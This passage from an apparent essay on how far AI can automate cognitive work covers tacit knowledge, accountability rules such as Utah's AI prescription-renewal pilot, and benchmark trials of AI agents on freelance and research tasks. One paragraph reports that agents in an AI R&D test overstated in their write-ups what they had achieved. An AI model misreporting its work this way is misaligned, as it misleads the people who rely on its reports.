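**Somatic** tacit knowledge is held in the body. Collins pointed out that rules for riding a bicycle exist but people can't apply them fast enough, which is no obstacle for a machine with sensors and motors. In office work, most fast typists can hit the right keys but would struggle to fill in a blank keyboard from memory. Their skill doesn't protect jobs from automation, because software produces text without a keyboard. Bodily skill matters far more for a mechanic who adjusts a machine by its feel and sound, because an AI would need a body and recordings of sensations that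 nobody has collected. Somatic knowledge therefore limits forecasts about embodied work but hardly affects those about cognitive work.

**Collective** tacit knowledge is what people learn only by belonging to a group. Collins's example is cycling in traffic. A rider has to know what other road users will expect and tolerate, which differs between cities. In an office, it includes knowing that "let's come back to this" means no, or how blunt an email can be to a client who has had a bad year. Collins thought this kind was the real barrier. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that computers would not master human language until they were embedded in human society.

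More data has supplied a lot of this tacit knowledge. Language models learn from text that millions of people wrote to one another, and conversational AI was more persuasive than elite debaters in the British trial described earlier. Driverless taxis carry passengers through traffic in several American cities. Collins could reply that these systems have only copied a society's habits and will fall behind when those habits change, but developers can keep retraining them.

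The customs of a small group are harder for AI to learn, because a team of twelve writes few of them down. More context helps only if the AI attends the team's meetings, remembers them for months and is told about its mistakes. Colleagues correct a newcomer partly because they'll have to work with that person for years, and they may not bother to correct software. But a new hire starts out just as ignorant and usually learns the customs within months, so this looks like a delay before AI can fit into a team rather than a limit. The delay would be shorter if the AI could read all of the team's correspondence on its first day.

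### Scoring tasks for tacit knowledge

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to measure how much tacit knowledge each kind of work needs. Three language models rated about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four traits, giving each a 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means easiest to automate:

- **Performance variance:** how much trained workers differ at the task. Schaal takes large differences as a sign that evolution has not perfected the skill, which should make it easier for machines. This follows Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as mathematics, are often easy for computers, and the reverse.
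- **Data abundance:** how many digital examples of the task exist.
- **Tacit knowledge:** how much experience the task takes. The scale runs backwards, so a 2 means that it needs hardly any.
- **Algorithmic efficiency gap:** how little the task draws on things the human brain does unusually well, such as handling objects, reading people and using common sense.

A task's score is the unweighted average of the four. Managers, scientists and engineers are rated the most exposed, and maintenance, farm and construction workers the least.

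Work that looks easy to automate on the other three traits tends to require tacit knowledge gained through experience, and better-paid occupations require more of this knowledge. Schaal connects this to evidence that AI has hurt junior workers more than senior ones.

In this index, though, tacit knowledge cannot act as a limit. A task that needs the most tacit knowledge but gets full marks on everything else scores (2 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1.5. The index ranks it as easier to automate than a task that needs almost none but gets middling marks elsewhere, which scores (1 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. Someone who believed Polanyi's argument would give a task an overall score of zero whenever it scored zero for tacit knowledge. Schaal acknowledges choosing the equal weights, and no data support them over others.

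The ratings also measure training and seniority rather than tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Schaal's instructions to the models mention judgement and intuition, but then ask whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. Polanyi's examples of recognising a face and riding a bicycle take no seniority, so they would be rated as needing almost no tacit knowledge. A tax lawyer's work would be rated as needing a great deal, although much of it can be learned from books. Senior people earn more, so a measure of seniority was always likely to rise with pay.

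Performance variance has a similar problem. High variance counts toward a task's exposure, but it can also be a sign of tacit knowledge, which ought to lower the task's exposure. If the best traders far outperform others with the same training, they probably know something that they can't pass on.

No human checked the ratings. The models agreed reasonably well, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.81, and agreed most about tacit knowledge, perhaps because a job's seniority is easy to tell from a description. Gemini rated only about 60% of the tasks, and it rated jobs with "technician" in the title as far more exposed than the other models did. Schaal cites a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' index as validation, but this is weak evidence because both indices give physical work low scores. Schaal's index is better treated as a rough guide to which work junior people do than as a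 measure of what AI can't learn.

### An argument about the White House economists

The White House Council of Economic Advisers has about 35 staff, who advise the president and mostly produce text and numbers. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the council from 2013 to 2017, told Axios in October that if he had to choose between 20 of its staff and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). Many of his friends and former colleagues objected.

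Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, defended a stronger version, arguing that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council did when he ran it. He drew on two jobs he had held there. As a junior under President Clinton, he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped the chairs, Joseph Stiglitz and then Janet Yellen, with speeches. He thinks AI could easily do 95% of this under their direction. The other 5% was looking after Stiglitz on trips, including finding him a new tie after he spilled something on his. The chair spends most of the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, which Furman says AI can't do.

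Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, doubted that most people could split their own jobs into tasks. Furman has done so for two of his own jobs, though from memory and, for the junior one, about thirty years later. He has also used AI for parts of the work. With Claude's help, he built a website of economic data and analysis in his spare time, which Irwin estimates would once have taken thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. On the podcast episode *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), he described typing one sentence into a system he had built and getting a 90-page paper three hours later. He told Irwin that AI is still less creative than the best people and better at routine analysis, though each new model changes what counts as routine.

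Furman thinks most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body that hires similar people, are safer from automation than some CEA economists with decades of experience, because the junior staff run meetings and build coalitions. Schaal's ratings would rank the experienced economists as safer. If Furman is right, interpersonal work protects these jobs more than tacit knowledge does, and it will be hard to tell the two offices apart using exposure indices because they employ similar people.

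Former officials gave several reasons for thinking that he had underrated the staff. According to Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that a president wants to know how new figures fit the administration's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, which market analysis alone won't tell him. Most of this is relational knowledge, which somebody could supply by giving the AI the schedule and the agenda. Bernstein also said that reading the room is essential in a White House and that AI will probably always be bad at it. His case is stronger here because this is the collective knowledge of a very small group, although "always" is a strong claim. This argument also supports Furman's figure of ten people more than it supports 35, because few junior staff are in the room.

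Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who also worked at the council, replied in a Bloomberg column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) describes in detail in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战*. Sahm argues that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, and that people do this while AI tends not to. The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo there in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Economists on loan from universities can refuse more easily than political appointees because they have less to lose. Junior staff who have not yet absorbed all of the profession's doctrines are often the best at noticing that something is wrong, and sometimes they show it with only a puzzled look.

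This is nearly the opposite of Polanyi's argument. Sahm values these newcomers for what they haven't yet learned from the group, and a language model trained on the economics literature has absorbed more doctrine than anyone. The claim can also be tested. Current AI will readily criticise a plan when asked, but we don't yet know whether it would object without being asked or whether a president would listen. If it doesn't object unprompted, developers could train it to.

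Sahm's other example is a survey finding that nearly half of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The president asked why this was still true seven years into a recovery. The staff searched every dataset they could find and wrote several memos without reaching a good answer. Sahm says that AI would have sped up the data work but couldn't have written a better answer, because nobody had one. That doesn't follow, since AI has now answered mathematical questions that nobody had answered. Economic questions are harder to settle, though, because a computer can't check an explanation of household finances the way it can check a proof. Sahm's better point is that she kept thinking about the question. She later ran the survey it came from, and says that her well-known rule for spotting recessions grew out of those years.

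Casey Mulligan, who worked at the council in President Trump's first term, reported the opposite of what Furman expects. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists, because faster research increased demand for research. Two offices are not much evidence, but Furman's estimate has even less support on this point, because he counts the people needed to repeat the council's past work, not those it could use for new work.

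### Learning judgement without junior work

Furman says he would not be who he is without his junior job and the mentoring that came with it. Sahm replied that Furman's former staff went on to found a budget research centre at Yale, run economic policy at the Treasury and serve in later administrations, and that no model does that. Both describe a loss that the council would not notice in the year it replaced its juniors.

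Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in the commentary *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that AI has cut the subsidy behind such training. The routine work a junior does helps the firm pay for training them. If AI does that work for much less, the firm has to pay for the training separately, and a competitor may hire the person once they are trained. Each firm would then rather hire experienced people whom others have trained, even though all firms would be worse off if none trained anyone. This may partly explain why young workers in exposed occupations have done worse than older ones.

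Society already pays for training in some professions without expecting useful output from it. Autor (2024), in *Expertise, AI, and the Work of the Future*, contrasts school crossing guards, who need almost no training, with air traffic controllers, who need years of school and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Society pays for those hours because it can't do without controllers. It could do the same for economists or lawyers, but someone would have to decide to pay, and for most office jobs nobody has yet had to make that decision.

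AI may also speed up the training. In the customer-support study, agents who had used the assistant for a while kept some of their extra speed during outages, when it made no suggestions, so they had apparently learned from it. Autor says on the podcast 3 Takeaways that better tools could let people do some expert work with fewer years of school, as when nurse practitioners take on part of a doctor's job. But agents who follow good suggestions learn what the best agents already do, and the assistant could suggest those habits only because some agents had developed them without it.

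The loss of junior work does not show that AI can't do senior work, so it isn't a limit in Polanyi's sense. The harm depends on timing. Furman went from junior staffer to chair in about 17 years, so juniors the council doesn't hire in 2026 would be missing from its senior ranks in the early 2040s. If AI matches top experts at cognitive work before 2030, few employers will feel the shortage. If AI reaches that level around 2050, the expert panel's median, employers will run short of experienced people several years before AI can replace them. Schaal cites an estimate by the economist Enrique Ide that lost learning on the job could lower productivity growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, fears a worse outcome, in which experts retire with too few successors and AI comes up with the ideas because nobody else is left to do it.

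## Can responsibility for the result be handed to a machine?

In Jason Furman's smaller Council of Economic Advisers, AI would write most of the analysis, but the chair would still testify to Congress and take the blame for a bad forecast. This accountability role, answering legally or professionally for a result, could keep people employed even after AI has learned everything they know, because a court can fine an auditor and a licensing board can revoke a doctor's license, but neither can impose a comparable penalty on a language model.

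### A signature that takes seconds

In Britain, the partner in charge of a company's audit signs the report in their own name, and commits a criminal offence if they knowingly or recklessly let a materially misleading statement into it. Signing takes a few seconds, but the signature is valuable to investors only because the audit team spent the weeks before it testing invoices and questioning managers.

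Accountability is hard to list as a task because it has no duration of its own and covers all the other tasks. O\*NET's task list for civil engineers, for example, doesn't mention sealing drawings.

Adding "sign the drawings" to the task list wouldn't help much, because an index that weights tasks by working time would give the signature almost no weight, and one that weights tasks equally would give it about a twentieth. Either index could rate a job as 95% exposed even though it is illegal to sell the product without the signature.

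### Four ways to answer for a result

Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm, is the easiest kind of accountability to transfer. Employers and insurers already carry most of it for workers. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), an interview study of decision makers in fields such as medicine and law, reports that some AI vendors now offer to compensate law firms for losses from chatbot errors.

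Responsibility tied to a professional licence is much harder to transfer than liability for claims, because insurance can cover claims against a hospital but cannot restore a doctor's licence if she loses it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that many statutes place a professional duty on a registered natural person, and that a firm can deliver the regulated service only through that person. An AI system that drafts or advises in such a profession has no legal standing in it, however good its work is.

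Employees also answer to their managers. In interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), workers described checking AI output before using it, and one said that responsibility would "still remain with me". This kind of responsibility is probably the weakest protection for a job, since the employer can reassign it to somebody else. It can also be vague. *HAIF* (2026), a proposal for organising teams of people and AI, argues that firms mostly settle who owns AI-assisted work by informal habit, so after a mistake nobody can say who was responsible.

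Clients may also want someone to blame or trust. This overlaps with the preference for dealing with a person, but the client doesn't have to meet the person. A board that hires a famous consultancy may be paying partly for a name to point to if the plan fails, and the firm's reputation can serve that purpose even if it employs far fewer consultants. Elected judges have less room to hand work to machines in this way. One interviewee in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* thought judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could hurt their chances of re-election.

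### The engineer's seal

Engineering has one of the stricter sign-off rules. In the US, a licensed engineer has to seal the drawings for most public structures. The model law for state licensing rules lets engineers seal only work under their "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision. Florida also requires the engineer to be able to answer questions about the design decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt about her proficiency.

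Who did the calculations doesn't matter much under these rules. Engineers already seal drawings produced by junior staff and software, so an engineer could presumably seal an AI's design if she had directed the work and could defend it. If she sealed it after only skimming it, she would break the rule even if the bridge never failed. The rule therefore requires a minimum of human understanding for each project but doesn't limit how many projects one engineer can seal.

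### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a looser rule for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

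Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In hiring, for example, one trained recruiter could oversee software that rejects thousands of applicants a month.

The duty does not apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI that is part of a regulated product. Some researchers have missed the change. *Research with AI Agents* (2026), for example, says EU law already requires human validation of AI output in clinical pathology.

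### Prescription renewals in Utah

The law may be why Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude authorise a drug refill. US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press). But Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" that lets officials waive some laws for a company that wants to test a technology.

In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, and the service opened in January 2026. A patient proves her identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. If the AI finds nothing wrong, it renews the prescription for up to 90 days. The service covers about 190 medicines and cannot start a new one, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*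 (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to authorise prescription renewals, and the state's licensing division promises to take no action over it. A doctor's name may still appear on the prescription, but the division promises not to discipline this "named prescriber" as long as the doctor did nothing beyond being named and had no direct contact with the patient. Such a doctor provides a signature without the risk that normally makes one valuable. Anyone harmed by the AI can still sue the company.

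Under the agreement, human review shrinks in stages. Doctors check each of the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy gets them, and each of the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% a month, plus any cases that the AI, a pharmacist or a patient refers to them.

Utah has given AI permission to renew prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off, but there is little evidence that the AI has done so on any scale. In August, seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. From January to September the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Progress may be slow because, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, the count of 250 applies separately to each group of medicines.

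Utah is extending the approach anyway. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four such pilots, and two large health systems have signed on. The state has asked for outside help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test in which a physician still reviewed every refill. The American College of Physicians opposes renewing any prescription unless a physician reviews the renewal and is accountable for it at the time, because a refill request is sometimes when somebody notices that a patient is getting worse.

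Other critics worry about what happens after a mistake. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can turn to a named person with a licence, a licensing board and an insurer. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic summarises, four researchers trace responsibility for an automated renewal through the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it.

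### How many people one signature keeps

On one reading of these rules, every job that carries accountability will keep a person in it, because someone has to be able to lose a licence or go to prison. That threat makes people careful, and software updates can't reproduce that effect. Accountability is also one of the reasons Garicano gave for expecting some tasks to stay bundled.

On the other reading, one person can answer for the work of many, so the role survives but most of the jobs disappear. Partners in audit firms already sign for the work of large teams, and signing for the work of an AI would not be very different. Society wants careful work and compensation for victims, and testing and insurance might provide both.

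A small calculation shows how these readings differ. Suppose a clinic gets 10,000 renewal requests a month and a doctor spends six minutes on each. The work takes 1,000 hours, which is eight doctors working 125 hours a month. The clinic then adopts an AI that performs as Doctronic's did in its first five months, when it recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare. The other numbers are invented.

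| What doctors do with the AI's 7,200 approvals | Hours on approvals | Hours on referrals | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo each one (6 minutes) | 720 | 280 | 8.0 |
| Check each one for 2 minutes | 240 | 280 | 4.2 |
| Check each one for 30 seconds | 60 | 280 | 2.7 |
| Check a 10% sample for 2 minutes | 24 | 280 | 2.4 |

A doctor is responsible for the renewals in every row of the table, but the number of doctors the clinic needs ranges from eight to fewer than three. A rule like Florida's, which requires the signer to understand the work, pushes a clinic towards the top of the table, while Utah's agreement leads to the bottom.

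In the last row, 92% of the remaining hours are spent on referrals, so the clinic needs most of its remaining doctors for cases the AI can't handle, and hardly any because somebody has to sign. The need to handle these cases will protect fewer jobs as AI improves. Doctronic's reviewing doctors called 31% of the referrals too cautious, and the company says it can adjust the system. Without those overcautious referrals, the clinic would need about 1.8 doctors. If the AI completed only a quarter of requests, close to the figure for January to September, and doctors did the rest, it would need about six.

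A doctor who signs for more cases also carries more risk. In the pilot, at least one of two doctors endorsed 97% of the AI's recommended renewals. If the other 3% are doubtful, a single doctor who signed for all 7,200 approvals would have about 216 doubtful renewals a month on her licence. Most would be harmless, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the disagreements reported by then as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". But few doctors would accept this risk for an ordinary salary, which is presumably why the agreement protects the named prescriber.

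The company can take the risk instead if errors are rare enough. Suppose a successful claim costs $500,000. If one renewal in 100,000 leads to a claim, insurance has to cost at least $5 per renewal, which is more than the patient pays. If one in a million does, the minimum is 50 cents. Mello considers most of the medicines in the pilot low-risk, so a rate of one in a million is conceivable. A collapsed bridge could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an insurer might well insist that an engineer check the design even if the law did not. Insurers' requirements could therefore preserve some jobs after legal protection for them ends.

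*Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on medical liability, predicts that manufacturers will become liable for more as machines reach more judgements without human supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that where the legal standard is what a competent professional would do, a tool that is better than a person and cheap enough to use stops being optional for professionals. A duty of care could then push them to give work to AI, while licensing still keeps a named person responsible for it.

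### What human review adds

If human review catches many errors, that is an argument for the upper rows of the table, whatever the law requires. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

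The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, though they came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

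That is a problem for anyone who defends sign-off on grounds of quality, but the experiment has limits. The AI saw only the image, and the radiologists had to form their own view of each case, which is different from approving a finished report. Reviewers of finished work may make the opposite mistake. *Research with AI Agents* cites evidence that people tend to confirm automated decisions instead of questioning them. *Explainability matters* finds that doctors have a further reason to do so, because following the machine looks legally safer. *HAIF* adds that AI output gets less scrutiny because it looks polished, and that checking it well takes the same skilled people whose time the firm was trying to save.

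The Utah results can't show whether Doctronic's reviewers were careful or complacent. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information and usually agreed with the AI, bringing agreement to the 97% that the company quotes. Because a renewal counted if either doctor endorsed it, the second review could only raise the figure. A better test would have had a second doctor re-examine the approvals too. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

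A deeper problem is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found no public sign that the system can read a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes, yet patients need blood tests to take some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, safely. In the X-ray experiment, what helped was information the AI didn't have. A reviewer who sees only the AI's file has no such information, so her review is likely to add little, however conscientious she is.

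Adding a reviewer can also be unfair to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She named the pattern after the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the driver, because the blamed person shields the technology and its maker. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected during the night, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had to work out what was wrong. They received much of the blame.

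A doctor who spends 30 seconds on each of 7,200 approvals would be in much the same position. Utah avoids this by protecting the named prescriber, but a patient with a complaint then has to pursue a company whose terms limit what she can recover. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a compromise in which legislators would register the AI system, tie it to a registered individual who answers for it, and extend the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to its work. To be more than a crumple zone, that individual would need the time to check the work and the authority to switch the system off. A clinic would need more of these people if the law required more checking.

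## What have trials and labour data shown about work that needs only a screen?

A freelancer who designs logos needs no licence, can work from anywhere and may never speak to the client. Hardly any of the things that keep a doctor involved in renewing prescriptions apply, so if forecasters can cleanly separate cognitive work from other work anywhere, it should be in jobs whose whole product is a file. If needing only a screen were all that mattered, AI would also be about equally good at all of these jobs. Trials test this by giving AI real work and having people grade it. Labour data can show whether employers now hire fewer people for such work.

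### Documents, spreadsheets and slides

OpenAI's GDPval tests whether AI can produce work that professionals deliver in their jobs, such as a report or a set of slides. According to Epoch AI, the test covers the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and the five highest-earning predominantly digital occupations in each, with 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks in all. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A grader from the same field sees the task and two unlabelled answers, one by an AI and one by a human expert, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

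When OpenAI released the test in 2025, the best models matched or beat the experts in nearly half of the comparisons. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model did so in roughly 74%. That figure includes ties, so an AI only as good as the experts would score 75% if graders called half of the comparisons a tie and it won half of the rest. Even so, parity with experienced professionals is a strong result for AI.

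OpenAI's list of predominantly digital occupations includes concierges and social workers. For social work, GDPval measures how well an AI produces documents, such as the write-up of a family's case, but not how well it would handle a visit to the family. The expert panel's AGI would also have to manage that conversation.

In GDPval, somebody has also decided in advance what the document is for, which files matter and roughly what a finished answer looks like. An analyst often gets a vaguer request, such as "can you look into the Midwest numbers?", and most of the skill is in working out what her boss is worried about. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that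 AI could automate an entire digital profession.

The newest scores, from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, rate models with Elo, the system used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1,866 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro is third with 1,856, a gap that means Claude should win about 51% of direct comparisons between the two. The leading models are therefore almost level at this kind of work, but the ratings aren't win rates against people, so they don't settle how AI now compares with experts.

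### Whole freelance projects

AI has done far worse on complete projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had already finished. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied projects, which the researchers narrowed from 550 to 240. They include floor plans, animated adverts, data analysis and jewellery designs. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

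An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

To isolate screen-only work, the researchers used 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with the client (such as tutoring) or results that take a long time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking). This gives a very pure sample of screen-only work, but it leans towards design and media and contains little of the everyday work of a bank or a ministry.

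The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best result had risen from 6 of the 240 projects to 38. Sampling error on the 15.8% figure is about five percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the improvement. Stronger models have come out since.

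Part of the improvement came from changes in how the researchers ran the agents. The first trial allowed $30 of computing per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent then revised it. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the models alone improved. This matters less for forecasting, because employers can also use a critic and a bigger budget.

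Many of the early failures were far from acceptable. Scale Labs found that about 46% involved amateurish quality and 36% incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. In 15%, the work contradicted itself, for example when a house changed design between two views. A project could fail in several ways. The early successes were mostly sound effects, logos, adverts, written reports and data retrieval. Fable 5's work looks much better, but the Center for AI Safety says that none of the three Fable 5 examples it displays would pass as finished. An engagement ring, for instance, had crudely rounded prongs holding the stone.

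The researchers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, then used it on new ones:

| Models | Projects that people accepted | Projects that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted more than twice as many projects as people did. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are worst at using 3D software. Human review is therefore still worth paying for here, because people can see faults that the AI can't.

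The length of a freelance project was a poor predictor of whether AI could do it. Success did not fall as human hours rose, and may have increased slightly. The agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional does quickly, but in a few minutes they finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR bases its software forecasts on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI the longer they take a person, which holds fairly well for code but not for these projects. So the panel's forecast that AI will handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030 can't be used to predict when it will handle an eight-hour design job.

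Newer models do better on work with a checkable result. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks taken from professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Average scores are much higher (77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon), presumably because partly correct work earns credit.

Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. The tasks came from only one small organisation, but the result fits Brand and Burnham's warning well.

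### Research tasks at AI companies

AI companies have the most experience of handing screen-based work to agents, and the strongest reason to make it succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that when the company's staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March.

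The average combines very different results for different tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

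The 46% success rate applies to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which probably aren't typical of their work. People learn what agents are good at and keep the rest for themselves, which raises the success rate. As they come to trust agents more, they may also hand over harder work, which lowers it. The doubling since March could therefore understate or overstate how much the agents improved, but changes in which tasks people hand over are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise in seven months.

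Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could come up with new ideas, which seems to be the least routine part of research. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

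The agents also claimed more in their write-ups than they had achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question in its summary with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are hard to interpret as invention. The test also uses only one discovery. Most human researchers given the same problem and a few weeks would probably fail to match it too, because the methods that get published are the ones that worked.

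METR is more optimistic about the pace of progress in the same field. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Rapid improvement doesn't conflict with the less optimistic finding, because agents can become much better at carrying out research before they become good at choosing what to research.

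### Why AI does some digital tasks and not others

Monitoring a training run and writing serving code are done on the same screens at the same company, but one success rate is three times the other. The figures alone don't explain this gap, though the tasks differ in ways that also help explain the results of the other trials.

An agent monitoring a training run can find nearly everything it needs in the logs and charts. Most faults resemble earlier ones, and the agent can usually correct a misjudgment at its next check. By contrast, code that serves a model to users must fit a large existing system and particular chips, and be fast as well as correct. Some mistakes appear only when many people use the model at once, so an agent's code can pass every test the agent has and still fail.

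The cost of checking its own work probably matters even more for an agent than whether anyone can check it. A mathematical agent can test each step of a proof for almost nothing, so it can try thousands of approaches. A new training method can also be scored, but each attempt requires an expensive experiment, so a few thousand dollars covers only a few attempts. If this is right, the agents' weak result in Epoch AI's test is partly due to their budget, and a company willing to spend far more would get further. Another possible explanation is that the models had poor ideas.

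When an agent designs a ring or an animated advert, it struggles to see what is wrong. Software doesn't flag prongs that look poorly made. A designer notices them immediately, and an agent that can't is unlikely to fix them however many times it revises the file. This would explain why written reports were among the first freelance projects to pass. The agent also has to know what the client already has in mind, which is the kind of tacit knowledge Collins called relational. GDPval's task-setters write it down, but colleagues in a real office mostly don't.

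Whole projects also require many things to go right together. Suppose that a project has ten parts, each of which has to be acceptable, and that success on one part doesn't affect the others:

| AI's success rate on each part | Projects in which all ten parts pass |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.4% |
| 83% | 15.5% |
| 93% | 48% |
| 99% | 90% |

The Remote Labor Index's rise from 2.5% to 15.8% would then require the success rate on each part to increase only from about 69% to about 83%. Real projects have different numbers of parts, and a critic that sends work back for revision changes the calculation, but steady improvement in the parts should still produce very few finished projects for a long time, followed by a fairly rapid increase.

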